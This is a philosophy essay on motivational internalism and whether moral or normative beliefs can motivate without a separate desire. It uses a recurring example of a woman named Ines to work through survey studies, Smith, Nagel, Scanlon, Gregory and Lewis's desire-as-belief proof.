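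Michael Smith thinks that amoralists try to make moral judgements and fail, because they have not mastered moral concepts. Bromwich makes a related argument for unconditional internalism. Externalists credit amoralists with real moral judgements, she argues, because amoralists apply "right" and "wrong" to the same things as everyone else. But a person can apply a word correctly without understanding it. She borrows an example from Tyler Burge about a man she names Albert, who can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone. Albert doesn't fully understand what a sofa is, because he believes that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them.

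The example does show that correct classification is not enough for understanding. But Albert says strange things about sofas, whereas an amoralist may say nothing strange about morality. Bromwich acknowledges this difference, and says that she is using Albert only to undermine the externalists' assumption, not to explain what amoralists lack. The idea is also difficult to apply to Ines. She uses "ought" normally in the rest of her life and usually acts on it, so it would be odd if she had stopped understanding the word when the form arrived. She doesn't understand why she ought to decline, but the Ines who wrote the letter didn't understand that either.

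Svavarsdóttir also argues that internalists bear the burden of proof, because they rule out one of several possible explanations of Patrick's behaviour, that he has judged sincerely and is unmoved, before looking at any evidence. Bromwich answers with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then helps. In this case, Bromwich says, externalists rule out an explanation, since they cannot accept that Patricia's judgement *necessarily* motivated her. The two cases don't seem quite parallel, because an externalist of this kind can still allow that Patricia's judgement did motivate her and denies only that it had to, whereas an internalist must reject a whole explanation of Patrick's behaviour. Even if internalists do have more arguing to do, that doesn't show that they are wrong.

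### Motivation on condition that one is rational

Many internalists have adopted weaker, conditional versions, on which a judgement guarantees motivation only if the person meets a further condition. According to the best known of these, Smith's practicality requirement, someone who judges that it is right for them to do something in certain circumstances is either motivated to do it in those circumstances or practically irrational. On this view, Ines has judged that she ought to decline, and she is irrational.

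Supporters of such views often hold that a judgement about what one ought to do is a belief about what one has normative reason to do. If so, someone unmoved by that judgement fails by their own standards, as Ines seems to. She thinks there is better reason to tick one box than the other and feels no pull the other way, yet she treats the two as equal. Not knowing the reason doesn't excuse her, because she accepts that a good enough one exists.

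*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* describes two other conditions. One is psychological normality, which suits philosophers who think that a moral judgement is a disposition to act. A disposition can be present without showing itself, as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. Some noncognitivists say that moral judgements are dispositions of this kind, which produce motivation only in a normally functioning mind. The other condition is moral perceptiveness. McDowell and others have argued that someone who properly sees what a situation requires will be moved to do it. Ines has not seen why she ought to decline, so she fails to meet this condition both when she writes to decline and when she ticks "accept".

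Like Korsgaard, conditional internalists must state their condition without making the thesis trivial. Andrew Sneddon raises a second difficulty by considering people whose motivation agrees with their moral judgements but comes entirely from something else. For example, Ines might tick "decline" solely because she hates the commute. Sneddon thinks such people can judge sincerely and need not be irrational. But Ines is still motivated to decline, so the case counts only against internalists who think the judgement itself must supply the motivation.

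Bromwich complains that conditional internalism is hard to tell apart from externalism, since both allow a sincere judgement without any motivation. They differ because Smith thinks a person who makes such a judgement has gone wrong as a reasoner, and an externalist doesn't have to think so. An externalist can call Ines's indifference imprudent and Patrick's callous without faulting either's reasoning.

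### Depression

Cases of severe depression are the main reason philosophers gave up the unconditional thesis. Michael Stocker observed that people who are exhausted or in despair may see all the good they could do and have no desire to do it. Alfred Mele imagines Eve, who has unexpectedly lost her husband and children. She still believes she has a duty to look after her sick uncle, but she no longer has any motivation to do so. It is hard to believe that she must have changed her mind about the duty. An unconditional internalist has to say that she has, or that she is still slightly motivated. A conditional internalist can say that depression has made her irrational, or that her mind is not functioning normally.

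Some externalists who are Humeans about motivation also conclude from such cases that Eve's moral judgement never motivated her. They think a separate desire did, and that depression has taken it away. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, argues that this does not follow, because whether motivation always accompanies a judgement is a separate issue from where the motivation comes from. A judgement might always come with motivation that has some other source, or it might itself be a source of motivation that sometimes fails.

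Swartzer says externalists need a principle to get from Eve's case to the Humean conclusion, such as that if someone can be in a state of mind without being motivated, that state cannot be the ultimate source of motivation when motivation does occur. But people can also have desires without being motivated. He quotes Caitlin Davies, who said of her depression that she wanted to go outside and be with her friends but couldn't, no matter how much she wanted to. Russell Goddard had electroshock therapy in the hope of getting to his son's wedding, but when the day came he could not get out of bed, which he said broke his heart. If these people had desires that did not motivate them, the principle implies that desires are not the ultimate source of motivation either, and the Humean theory is false.

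Humeans can respond in several ways, but Swartzer argues that internalists can use the same responses:

- A Humean may insist that desires necessarily motivate, so that Russell did not really want to go. That is hard to accept of a heartbroken father, and it resembles the internalist's insistence that Eve has not really judged.
- Perhaps Russell was motivated, but too weakly to notice. Then Eve may be too.
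- Mele holds that people cannot desire to do what they are convinced they would fail to do, and can only wish for it. A jogger too tired to run another lap is an example. Depressed people may expect to fail at everything, much as dogs that have learned that they cannot escape electric shocks stop trying to escape. But if an expectation of failure explains why Russell stays in bed, it can also explain why Eve does not visit her uncle.

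Swartzer's argument seems right. Eve remains a good counterexample to unconditional internalism, but her case cannot show that a judgement is never the source of motivation. Similarly, if Ines ticks "accept" because she is depressed, we learn very little about what moved the Ines who wrote the letter. Swartzer also mentions psychological evidence that depressed people mainly lose motivation to look after their own interests, and keep more of their moral motivation. Ines's "ought" concerns her own interests, so depression would be more likely to weaken her motivation to act on it.

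### Psychopaths and Anna's telephone

Some psychopaths say that they know what is wrong and do not care, so they seem to be real amoralists, people who make moral judgments without being moved by them. Adina Roskies made a similar claim about patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. These patients pass tests of moral thinking but do not seem to be moved by moral considerations. Michael Cholbi, and also Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, replied that it is unclear both whether these patients have moral beliefs and whether they lack moral motivation. A brain scan or a reasoning test cannot settle this alone, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a moral belief.

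Shaun Nichols therefore surveyed people who were not philosophers. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says that he knows hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When asked, 85% said that John really understands that it is wrong. Nichols concluded that Smith's kind of internalism does not fit the ordinary concept of moral judgement.

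Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. They also found faults in the design. The story doesn't rule out that John has some weak motivation not to kill, which would be enough for most internalists. Readers may credit John with understanding because they want to blame a murderer. Understanding that something is wrong also may not be the same as believing it.

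In the researchers' own story, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that taking the other would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she feels no impulse at all to take the left one. As with Ines's two boxes, Anna has no competing wish that could mask a weak motivation. The researchers varied the explanation of her indifference and asked some people whether she *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, and others whether she *believes* it. In one version, used as a check, the phones differ in colour and Anna does feel torn.

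| What the story says about Anna | "She understands" | "She believes" |
|---|---|---|
| She feels torn, but prefers the colour of the other phone | 85% of 33 people | 80% of 44 |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% of 43 | 70% of 40 |
| She lacks empathy, like a psychopath | 76% of 83 | 46% of 79 |
| It gives no explanation | 55% of 42 | 36% of 36 |
| She calls things "wrong" only because most people do | 51% of 77 | 45% of 88 |

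Fewer people said that Anna believes it is wrong when she had no motivation than when she felt torn, and the fewest said so when the story did not explain her lack of motivation. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume moral judgements bring motivation unless something seems to be blocking it. That fits conditional internalism fairly well. The groups were small, though, and the difference in answers about belief between the psychopathic Anna and the unexplained one was not statistically significant. Blame does not seem to explain why so many people said that Anna understood it was wrong, because fewer said so when she shot a hiker than when she chose a phone.

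The version in which Anna merely follows other people's use of "wrong" directly tests the inverted-commas reply. Nearly half the participants still said that she believes it is wrong, about as many as said so of the psychopathic Anna. So when people say that an amoralist has a moral belief, they may mean only this second-hand kind. When the researchers asked whether Anna *herself thinks* it is wrong, the figure fell to 20%, compared with 49% for the psychopath. Ines's judgement is second-hand in a different way, because she has adopted Tom's verdict as her own view. But even if she were fully motivated, people might well hesitate to say that she "herself thinks" she ought to decline, simply because she is relying on Tom.

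### Believing "on some level"

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* explains the disagreement differently. It distinguishes thin belief, which is just representing something as true, from thick belief, which also involves some emotional endorsement, a willingness to assert the thing or a tendency to act on it. If internalists mean thick belief and externalists mean thin belief, both may be right, and their dispute is merely verbal.

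In four experiments, the researchers told online participants about someone who had lost all motivation to do what they once thought they should. They asked half the participants whether the person "believes" that they ought to do it, to bring thick belief to mind, and the other half whether, "at least on some level", the person "thinks" so. In the first experiment, with 164 people, Michael is a politician who once worked hard for the poor and now cares only about his family and friends. 78% of those asked the "on some level" question said yes, compared with 60% of those asked the "believes" question. When Michael was greedier and would not help even if it required almost no sacrifice, the figures were 69% and 46%. Only 6% thought that a politician who had always served the rich believed, even on some level, that he ought to help the poor, which suggests that people were not saying yes indiscriminately.

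The gap was much larger when Michael was a resentful sandwich-shop worker who lied about his overtime. In that version, 76% said he thinks on some level that he ought to tell the truth, but only 17% said he believes it. When the researchers added that he knew of no morally valid reason against honesty, the figures were 55% and 16%. They also described Connie, a copy editor who has stopped correcting comma splices because her authors keep reversing her changes. Most people (65%) said she still believes she ought to correct them, and 87% said she thinks so on some level. Her "ought" is not moral, so her case is closer to Ines's than the politician's or the liar's is.

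These results probably do not make the whole dispute verbal. The two questions differ in more than one way, and "at least on some level" surely makes it easier to say yes. Björnsson and colleagues found almost no difference between asking whether the psychopathic Anna "believes" and whether she "herself thinks" that her choice is wrong, so that phrase may affect answers much more than the word "thinks" does. But the distinction between thin and thick belief helps with Ines. She represents it as true that she ought to decline, so she has the thin belief. Whether she has the thick one depends on how much weight we give to her sincere advice to her sister and how much to what she does with the form.

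No survey could establish that an unmoved judgement is impossible, because internalists make a claim about every possible case and participants gave their opinions about only a few. What ordinary people say is still relevant evidence if the necessity is supposed to follow from our ordinary concept of a moral judgement, as most internalists have thought. A large majority either way would then count against one side, but a figure near half could mean that many people are mistaken or that they have different concepts. Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund asked directly whether it *could be the case* that an unmoved Anna thinks she is morally required to give to charity, and in most of their scenarios a majority said yes. But "could" may mean only that nothing we know rules it out, so someone might say no merely because they find it very unlikely.

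The unmoved people in these stories also differ from Ines in that they generally know the reasons for acting. Anna has heard about the starving children, and Michael remembers why he should help the poor. Sackris (2021) argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* that there is little reason to think people's moral judgements about their own actions all motivate in the same way. If he is right, judgements that people take on trust might motivate them less reliably than judgements they reach by seeing the reasons, in which case results about Anna would be a poor guide to Ines.

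### Planets and moral beliefs

Suppose everyone agreed that an unmoved person cannot judge that they ought to act. One explanation would be the constitutive view, on which motivation is part of the judgement. The judgement might be a desire, as noncognitivists think, or a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Ines would then lack part of the judgement, and her mind would differ from that of someone who really judges that they should decline.

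Jon Tresan offers another explanation, by analogy with planets. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we don't call something a planet unless it does. If the same rock drifted off into space, it would stop being a planet, though its composition would not change. Likewise, Tresan suggests, a state of mind may count as a moral belief only if motivation accompanies it, even though the state is an ordinary belief that does not itself motivate. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* explains that this non-constitutive internalism is compatible with almost any account of what moral beliefs are about, and with the Humean theory of motivation.

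Tresan argues that the usual intuitions support nothing stronger than this. If people refuse to say that an unmoved Anna believes her choice is wrong, their refusal may reflect when they would use the words "believes it is wrong", not what such a belief consists of. This seems correct, and it limits what the experiments could show even if their results were unanimous. It also weakens a well-known argument for noncognitivism, which relies on the premises that moral judgements necessarily come with motivation and that mere beliefs do not. If the necessity comes from how we classify states of mind, moral judgements could still be mere beliefs.

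On the communal version that Tresan prefers, a belief counts as moral if beliefs with that content are accompanied by motivation in the believer's community, even if the believer is not motivated. So Patrick can make moral judgements because he lives among people like Virginia. Philosophers who favour such views point out that a whole community of amoralists is much harder to imagine than a single one. Joshua Gert and Mele reply by describing a planet whose inhabitants have all become listless after a worldwide catastrophe. These people seem to go on making moral judgements, though none is now motivated. Defenders of the communal view can answer that these people used to be motivated, and that we would be less sure that a community that had never been motivated was making moral judgements.

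M. S. Bedke takes account of this history by arguing that one purpose of moral judgements is to motivate people, because judgements that did so helped our ancestors to cooperate. A judgement that fails to motivate is then a defective judgement, much as a heart that cannot pump is a defective heart. Bedke contrasts the lone amoralist with a community whose members behave well only because they fear a dictator's punishments. They pick up our moral vocabulary from radio signals and apply it correctly, as a fad, but using it never motivates any of them. He thinks that they make no moral judgements, since nothing in their practice gives the words the purpose of guiding action.

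Similarly, telling someone what they ought to do would plausibly have little point in a community where people accepted verdicts like Tom's but were never moved by them. But one person could still accept a verdict and remain unmoved. If the communal and purpose-based views are extended to advice, Ines does judge that she ought to decline, because she lives among people who usually act on such judgements. On Bedke's view, her judgement would also be failing to serve its purpose.

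If we instead require the motivation to be Ines's own, she has not judged that she ought to decline, but the reason is no longer very deep. She could have exactly the same belief when she ticks "accept" as when she writes to refuse, and it would count as a judgement about what she ought to do only if she were also motivated. Whether such a judgement can occur without motivation is then partly a question of what to call her state. If we call it a judgement only when she is motivated, we would still not know where the motivation comes from. It might come from the belief itself, or from a desire she has when she refuses but not when she accepts.

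## Can a belief move someone without a separate desire?

The argument that people never act without a desire usually starts from goals. Anyone who does something intentionally is trying to bring something about, and Michael Smith, who proposed the practicality requirement, thinks that no belief can amount to having a goal. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, relies on the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires:

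1. A motive is a state of mind that consists in having a goal.
2. A mismatch with the world is grounds for changing a belief, but in the case of a goal it is grounds for changing the world.
3. So no belief can consist in having a goal. Only a state that the world should fit can do that, and desires seem to be the only such states.

Suppose Ines's letter is lost in the post. When she hears that the firm is still expecting her, she keeps her goal of refusing and writes again. If she hears instead that Tom confused two firms, she gives up her belief that she ought to refuse. Her goal and her belief respond to different discoveries, so they are plausibly different states, or at least different aspects of one state.

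### Objections to this account of desire

Elsewhere Smith replaces the metaphor of fit with a claim about what happens when a person perceives that something is not so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about.

The word "perceives" creates a problem for Smith's account. If perceiving that something is not so means coming to believe that it is not, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If it means only that things look that way, the account is false, since a stick half under water looks bent but people still believe it is straight. David Sobel and David Copp add cases that Smith's test misclassifies. A man who has never won anything stays sure that his lottery number will come up tonight, whatever the odds, so the test classifies his belief as a desire. A basketball fan stops wanting her team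 to win as soon as it starts losing, so the test classifies her desire as a belief.

In *Changing direction on direction of fit*, Alex Gregory (2012) proposes that direction of fit concerns what ought to fit what, rather than what usually does. On this view, the gambler's conviction is still a belief, because it ought to match the facts even though it doesn't. Smith's talk of "grounds" for changing a belief or the world was already close to this.

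Another worry is that the conclusion is trivial. Hopes, wishes and intentions also have the direction of fit that Smith ascribes to desires, and he is willing to replace "desire" with "pro-attitude", Davidson's term for any state of this kind. But if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire whenever someone acts, a point made in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Philip Pettit (1987) objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* that Smith had neither brought out the central issue between the two sides nor given arguments that would settle it. The argument also leaves open where the desire comes from.

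### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim in the Humean theory is that anyone who acts intentionally wants something. If this is right, Ines wants to refuse by the time she writes her letter. The strong claim is that this desire, or another desire that gave rise to it, existed before the belief. If that is right, Ines already wanted something before Tom spoke, and her desire to refuse came from it.

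Neil Sinhababu defends a version of the theory with two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and nothing else. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is itself a desire. He notes that this version is stronger than the one Smith defends. Arguments from direction of fit support at most the first claim, because they concern what Ines's mind is like when she acts, not how it came to be that way.

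### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel accepted the weak claim in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) but denied that it favoured Hume. Some desires, such as hunger, come over people. Others, which Nagel called motivated desires, come from decision and deliberation. Everyone agrees that one desire can lead to another in this way. Someone who wants a Picasso and discovers that the painting in front of them is one will want to buy it. Nagel claimed that people sometimes form a desire because they see a reason, without any earlier desire behind it. For example, a man who realises that his heel is resting on someone's gouty toe comes to want to move his foot. He has this desire because he took the other person's pain as a reason, so the desire doesn't explain why he took it as one.

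On Nagel's view, then, Ines needs only a desire to refuse in addition to her belief, and the belief itself accounts for that desire. Unlike the man with the heavy heel, she sees no particular reason, so she would have to form the desire just from judging that there is a good enough reason.

Smith thinks Nagel misdescribes his own position. To motivate a desire, a belief would have to contain a goal, and no belief can. But a belief may *explain* a desire without being a motive for it. Ines believes that Tom is reliable and that he says she ought to refuse, so she concludes that she ought to refuse. The two beliefs explain her conclusion, but we wouldn't call them her motives for drawing it. Her belief that she ought to refuse might explain her desire to refuse in the same way. Nagel can therefore accept Smith's correction and keep his argument against the strong claim.

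Humeans also have to allow at least one transition of this kind. Suppose someone wants a Picasso and knows that this painting is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy it, even though nothing else they want counts against buying it. Smith agrees with Kantian philosophers that this person is irrational, though there may be nothing wrong with their beliefs. Most people who want an end come to want the means without a further desire to want the means, because they are disposed to form desires in this way. Some dispositions to form desires are therefore not themselves desires, and it is fair to ask why people could not also be disposed to want to do what they believe they ought to do.

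Humeans can reply that the new desire in the Picasso case depends on an earlier desire, whereas Nagel thinks beliefs alone can produce a desire. Davidson suggested that in examples like the gouty toe we take a background desire for granted, presumably a desire not to hurt people. Smith shows that even philosophers who think reason requires such desires can disagree about whether a background desire is needed. His "belief-rationalists" think that in a rational person certain beliefs produce the desire by themselves. His "desire-rationalists" think the beliefs need a background desire, but one that every fully rational person has.

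A belief-rationalist would say that Ines's belief produced her desire to refuse, as premises produce a conclusion. A desire-rationalist would say that Ines, being rational, already wanted to do whatever she ought to do, and learned from Tom that she ought to refuse. Both can explain why depression might leave Ines unmoved. For the belief-rationalist, it could block the step from belief to desire. For the desire-rationalist, it could remove the background desire or stop her from drawing on it. Smith concluded in 1988 that nothing in the way people ordinarily explain their desires favours one account over the other. If so, the strong claim could be true of Ines and still give little support to Humeans who think that a perfectly rational person might not care what they ought to do.

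### Scanlon on judgement and intention

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives desire a smaller role than Nagel does. A rational person who judges that they have sufficient reason to do something normally forms the intention to do it, and Scanlon thinks the judgement is enough to explain both the intention and the action. On this view, Ines needs an intention to refuse as well as her belief, but insofar as she is rational, she will form that intention without needing a separate desire.

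Scanlon does recognise desires in a narrower sense. A person has such a desire when their attention keeps returning to considerations in favour of something, as it does to the thought of a cold drink on a hot afternoon. The reason behind Tom's advice can hardly give Ines a desire of this kind, since she knows only that there is one. If she writes the letter anyway, her case supports Scanlon's view that people can act without such a desire.

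A review in *Mind* of Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) gives a similar example. Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at the soup kitchen. He says that he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. But if the kitchen had closed early, Kunal might have told his partner that he had *wanted* to help. The reviewer takes this to suggest that "want" has a broad sense that covers any goal-directed state, and a narrower one in which Kunal can truly say that his belief, not a want, moved him.

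Humeans can reply that an intention is also a state that the world should fit, so an intention to refuse is already a desire in the broad sense. That saves the weak claim but makes it uninformative. If they use "desire" in a sense that excludes intentions, the argument from direction of fit no longer shows that Ines needs a desire, because her having a goal could consist in her intention.

### States that are both belief and desire

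Perhaps Ines doesn't even need an intention besides her belief, because the belief is itself a desire. Philosophers use the word "besire" for a state that is both a belief and a desire. Smith argues that besires cannot exist, because a besire that something is so would tend both to disappear and to last when the person perceived that it was not so.

That would be a contradiction if the state had both directions of fit towards the same thing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Margaret Little and others think it has them towards different things. Ines's state should fit the facts about whether she *ought* to refuse, and what she *does* should fit the state. There is nothing odd about a single state that she would give up if she learned of Tom's mistake, but would keep and act on again if she learned that her letter had gone astray.

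So besires are possible, but that doesn't show that Ines has one. The Ines who ticks "accept" seems to respond to evidence exactly as the letter-writer does, and gives her sister the same advice. If the letter-writer has a besire, then either the other Ines has it too and it has no effect on her, or she is in a different state that matches it in every respect except motivation. In the second case, it would be simpler to say that both women have the belief and only the letter-writer has the desire.

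### Are desires beliefs about reasons?

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, proposes that all desires to act are beliefs, and that to want to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. This lets him accept that judgements about what we ought to do are beliefs, that they can motivate us, and that only desires can motivate us, three claims that otherwise seem to conflict. The proposal also explains why people change what they want when they get new evidence. For example, someone offered a spare plane ticket to China decides whether they want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather.

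If Gregory is right, Ines needs no separate desire in addition to her belief. Her belief that she ought to refuse includes the belief that she has a reason to refuse, which is already a desire to refuse. The weak claim is then true of her and the strong claim is false, because having the belief is enough for her to have the desire.

Gregory's view also implies that an adviser can give someone a motivation that he doesn't have himself. Gregory (2017), in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, points out that judgements about what *other* people ought to do seem to involve no inclination. Jane may judge that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present without that judgement by itself moving her to do anything. Likewise, Tom can believe that Ines ought to refuse the job while hoping that she takes it. When Ines accepts what he says, she comes to believe that she ought to refuse, and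 on Gregory's view that belief is a desire.

Appetites such as hunger look like a counterexample to desire-as-belief, since hunger doesn't seem to be a belief about anything. Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger, which is in the stomach, from the desire to eat. A person on a religious fast can have the feeling without the desire, and a polite guest can have the desire without the feeling. The review in *Mind* gives a harder case. Someone who has been working in the sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds them of a strawberry smoothie. They feel strongly drawn to drink it, even though they know it would taste awful and are convinced they have no reason to drink it. They seem to have the desire without the belief. Kael McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, also argues that Gregory overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence, and that desires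 are more like perceptions of value than beliefs.

Neither objection matters much for Ines, because both are objections to the claim that every desire is a belief about reasons. Her case needs only the converse, that every such belief is a desire. Gregory himself describes a more modest view on which some desires are "brute" and only reflective ones are beliefs about reasons.

The Ines who ticks "accept" is more of a problem for Gregory. He says that desires have the power to motivate people even when they don't, just as beer has the power to make people drunk even when it is still in the bottle. He thinks a smoker who knows she should give up does want to, but can't summon the motivation. He would have to say that Ines, too, wants to decline but isn't motivated to. This is believable of the smoker, who is frustrated with herself. Ines isn't frustrated, and it is odd to insist that she wants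 something to which she is wholly indifferent. Even if she does want it, Gregory would still need to explain why the letter-writer's desire moved her and this Ines's didn't, so the gap that other philosophers find between belief and desire would reappear between desire and motivation.

### Smith's ideal adviser

Smith's position lies between the Humeans' and Nagel's. He keeps the weak claim, since he thinks desires and beliefs about means explain every action. But he thinks believing one ought to do something can give a rational person a desire that does not derive from an earlier one.

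He argues for this from an account of what such a belief is about. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates the view that a state of affairs is desirable if we would want it once our beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. This requires beliefs free of ignorance and error, and desires that form a coherent and unified set. As with the squash player, Smith pictures this improved self as an adviser to the actual person. So when Ines believes that she ought to refuse, she believes roughly that a fully rational Ines, looking at her situation, would want her to refuse.

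Suppose Ines believes this but has no desire to refuse. According to Smith, her state of mind is incoherent. She could make it coherent by dropping the belief, but if she has no grounds for doing so, her only option is to acquire the desire. If she tends towards coherence, she will acquire it. She doesn't also have to want to be coherent or to obey her ideal self. So Smith adds to Ines's belief a tendency towards coherence, and then the desire that results from it.

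A belief of this kind amounts to an unexplained verdict, since Ines can believe that an ideal adviser would want her to refuse without knowing why. Someone who knows that the office will close can work out what their ideal adviser would say, whereas Ines has to rely on Tom to tell her. On Smith's account, both end up with the same belief, and it produces the desire in the same way. The case Williams called secondary would then be a fairly pure example of how normative beliefs motivate people in general.

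Why should it be incoherent not to want what one's ideal self would want one to want or do? The parallel claim about beliefs is hard to resist. If Ines thinks that a fully informed Ines would believe the firm is in trouble, she can't sensibly go on believing that it is sound, because her fully informed self knows more. It is less clear what advantage the ideal adviser has when it comes to desires. One advantage is information, and if Ines thinks that her adviser shares her basic concerns and merely knows more, ignoring the advice does seem incoherent. But the adviser's desires are also more unified than hers, and she might reasonably ask why that should matter to her. David Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects the starting assumption that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational.

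Smith has given up part of his own theory. He used to argue that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, so there would be a single answer to what is desirable. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who reason as carefully as they can, yet Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. He admits that he could not show that either had reasoned badly without assuming what he was trying to prove. This matters less for advice about Ines's career than for a moral verdict, because the career advice can depend on what *her* ideal self would want. If Tom told her that the job was morally wrong, and their ideal selves disagreed about morality, he might be telling her what his ideal self would advise rather than what hers would.

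### Can an adviser's wish move the person who gets the advice?

Robert Johnson doubts that Smith's adviser has much to do with motivation. When an ideal adviser wants the angry squash player to leave the court, the adviser wants someone else to act, which isn't a motivation to leave the court. The actual player may not have that motivation either. So a player can have a reason to leave although nobody, rational or otherwise, is moved to do so. Sobel makes a related point about explanation. If the player doesn't realise that he is dangerous, his reason for leaving explains nothing he does. It doesn't explain what his ideal self does either, because his ideal self isn't dangerous.

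Ariela Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that a good adviser must consider the actual person's motivations. She uses Nagel's distinction to say which ones. If Tubert wants to spend the day at the beach, and so wants to take the number 5 bus, her adviser should treat the wish for the beach as fixed but can ignore the wish for the bus if that bus goes somewhere else. The adviser must also allow for the person's abilities. On this model, a person's reasons always connect with a motivation they already have, even if they haven't noticed the connection. She answers Sobel that a reason only has to be *able* to explain the action, which it is if there is some possible situation in which the person, in the same circumstances, acts because of that consideration.

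This deals with Johnson's complaint that motivation has dropped out of the account. But Tubert adds that an adviser would never recommend acting on considerations that the person could not recognise and respond to, just as nobody would advise a friend to fly to work by flapping their wings. Nate's surprise party shows that unexplained verdicts are an exception, because he only has to be able to respond to his friend's advice. People's limitations restrict what they can do, and so what an adviser can sensibly recommend, but people need not be able to appreciate the grounds for the advice.

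Johnson and Sobel were writing about what reasons are, not about what happens when someone believes they have one. But Johnson's point applies to belief too, because an ideal adviser's wish that Ines refuse is not Ines's own wish. Smith connects the adviser's wish to Ines's motivation through her tendency towards coherence. Ines's wish for work that lasts is part of what makes the advice correct, but it cannot move her to refuse in the ordinary way, because she doesn't know that refusing has anything to do with it. Tubert's model, which suggests that her motivation lay in this wish all along, therefore doesn't support the strong claim, though it may seem to.

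### Did the desire come first?

Humeans sometimes defend the strong claim by pointing out that people with the same moral belief behave differently. Many people believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, but only some of them donate. If the belief were enough, they should all feel some inclination to give. Russ Shafer-Landau replies that those who don't give may have other beliefs that explain the difference, or stronger motives not to give. He also appeals to experience, since people who have resisted a temptation usually explain that it was the right thing to do and don't mention a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such explanations settle little, because people are often wrong about what moved them, and a Humean can say that an unnoticed desire was at work.

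A Humean who says this about Ines should still be able to say what the unnoticed desire was for. It can't be her wish for work that lasts, just as Nate's love of surprise parties couldn't have motivated him to go home. The strong claim needs a desire that connects with something she does believe, such as a desire to do whatever she ought to do or to follow Tom's advice. Her belief that she ought to refuse would then show her how to satisfy that desire, as a belief about which bus goes to the beach does for someone who wants to go there.

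A standing desire to do what one ought is hard to tell apart from the disposition that Smith describes. Either would lead Ines to want to refuse once she believed Tom, and to stop wanting to once he rang to say he had been wrong. But the desire also gives a person a motive to find out what they ought to do, while someone who is merely disposed to want whatever they come to believe they ought to do lacks that motive and might never ask. If Ines had gone to Tom because she was anxious to make the right choice, she would have had a suitable desire before he spoke. However, he told her without being asked, and her letter fits either explanation.

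## Can decision theory treat a desire as a belief about what is good?

Perhaps Ines's belief gave her the desire to refuse. David Lewis thought he could prove mathematically that a simple version of this explanation was false. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), which shares its title with Gregory's later book, he imagines that your department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend and good company, while Meane is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your inclinations, because you believe it would be good if Meane got the job.

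This looks like a belief moving someone without a desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like the wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like the wish to hire the best candidate. He adds that nobody ever said only the warm ones can move us. His opponent therefore needs the stronger claim that beliefs about what is good necessarily come with matching desires.

### Putting numbers on belief and desire

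Lewis states this claim in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. P(A) is how probable an agent thinks A is, and V(A) is how much they want A to be true, whether warmly or coldly. V(A) is an average of the values of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how probable each is given A. Suppose Ines gives taking the job a value of 0.9 if the office stays open and 0.1 if it closes, and thinks there is a 25% chance it will close. Then taking the job has a value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

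Let G be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. The thesis Lewis attacks is that, for any rational agent and any A,

V(A) = P(G).

He treats goodness as all or nothing, and values run from 0 to 1 so that they can match probabilities. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) emphasises that the thesis also requires G to be the same proposition whoever is considering A and whatever else they believe.

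### Lewis's proof

The proof is easiest to follow using the beliefs of an onlooker, such as Ines's sister before she has heard from Ines. Let A be the proposition that Ines refuses the job, and G the proposition that it would be good if she did. The sister thinks the four combinations of A and G being true or false are equally likely.

First, learning A cannot change V(A). The average already uses only the probabilities that things would have if A were true, and these stay the same when the sister learns that A *is* true. The thesis has to hold both before and after she learns this, so V(A) equals P(G) before and P(G given A) after. Since V(A) hasn't changed, P(G) and P(G given A) must be equal, and they must stay equal whatever else she learns.

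They don't. Suppose someone who knows Ines and the firm well tells the sister, "Either she'll turn it down or it would have been good if she had." The sister learns "A or G", which rules out only the case where both are false.

| | Before the news | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| G but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(G) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
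| P(G given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to the thesis, the sister's desire that Ines refuse now has degree 2/3. If she then hears that Ines has refused, her belief that this was good drops to 1/2, and her desire should drop with it. But learning A cannot change V(A), so the thesis contradicts itself. The contradiction arises because the earlier news makes refusing look better only by ruling out a case in which Ines takes the job, and V(A) does not depend on such cases.

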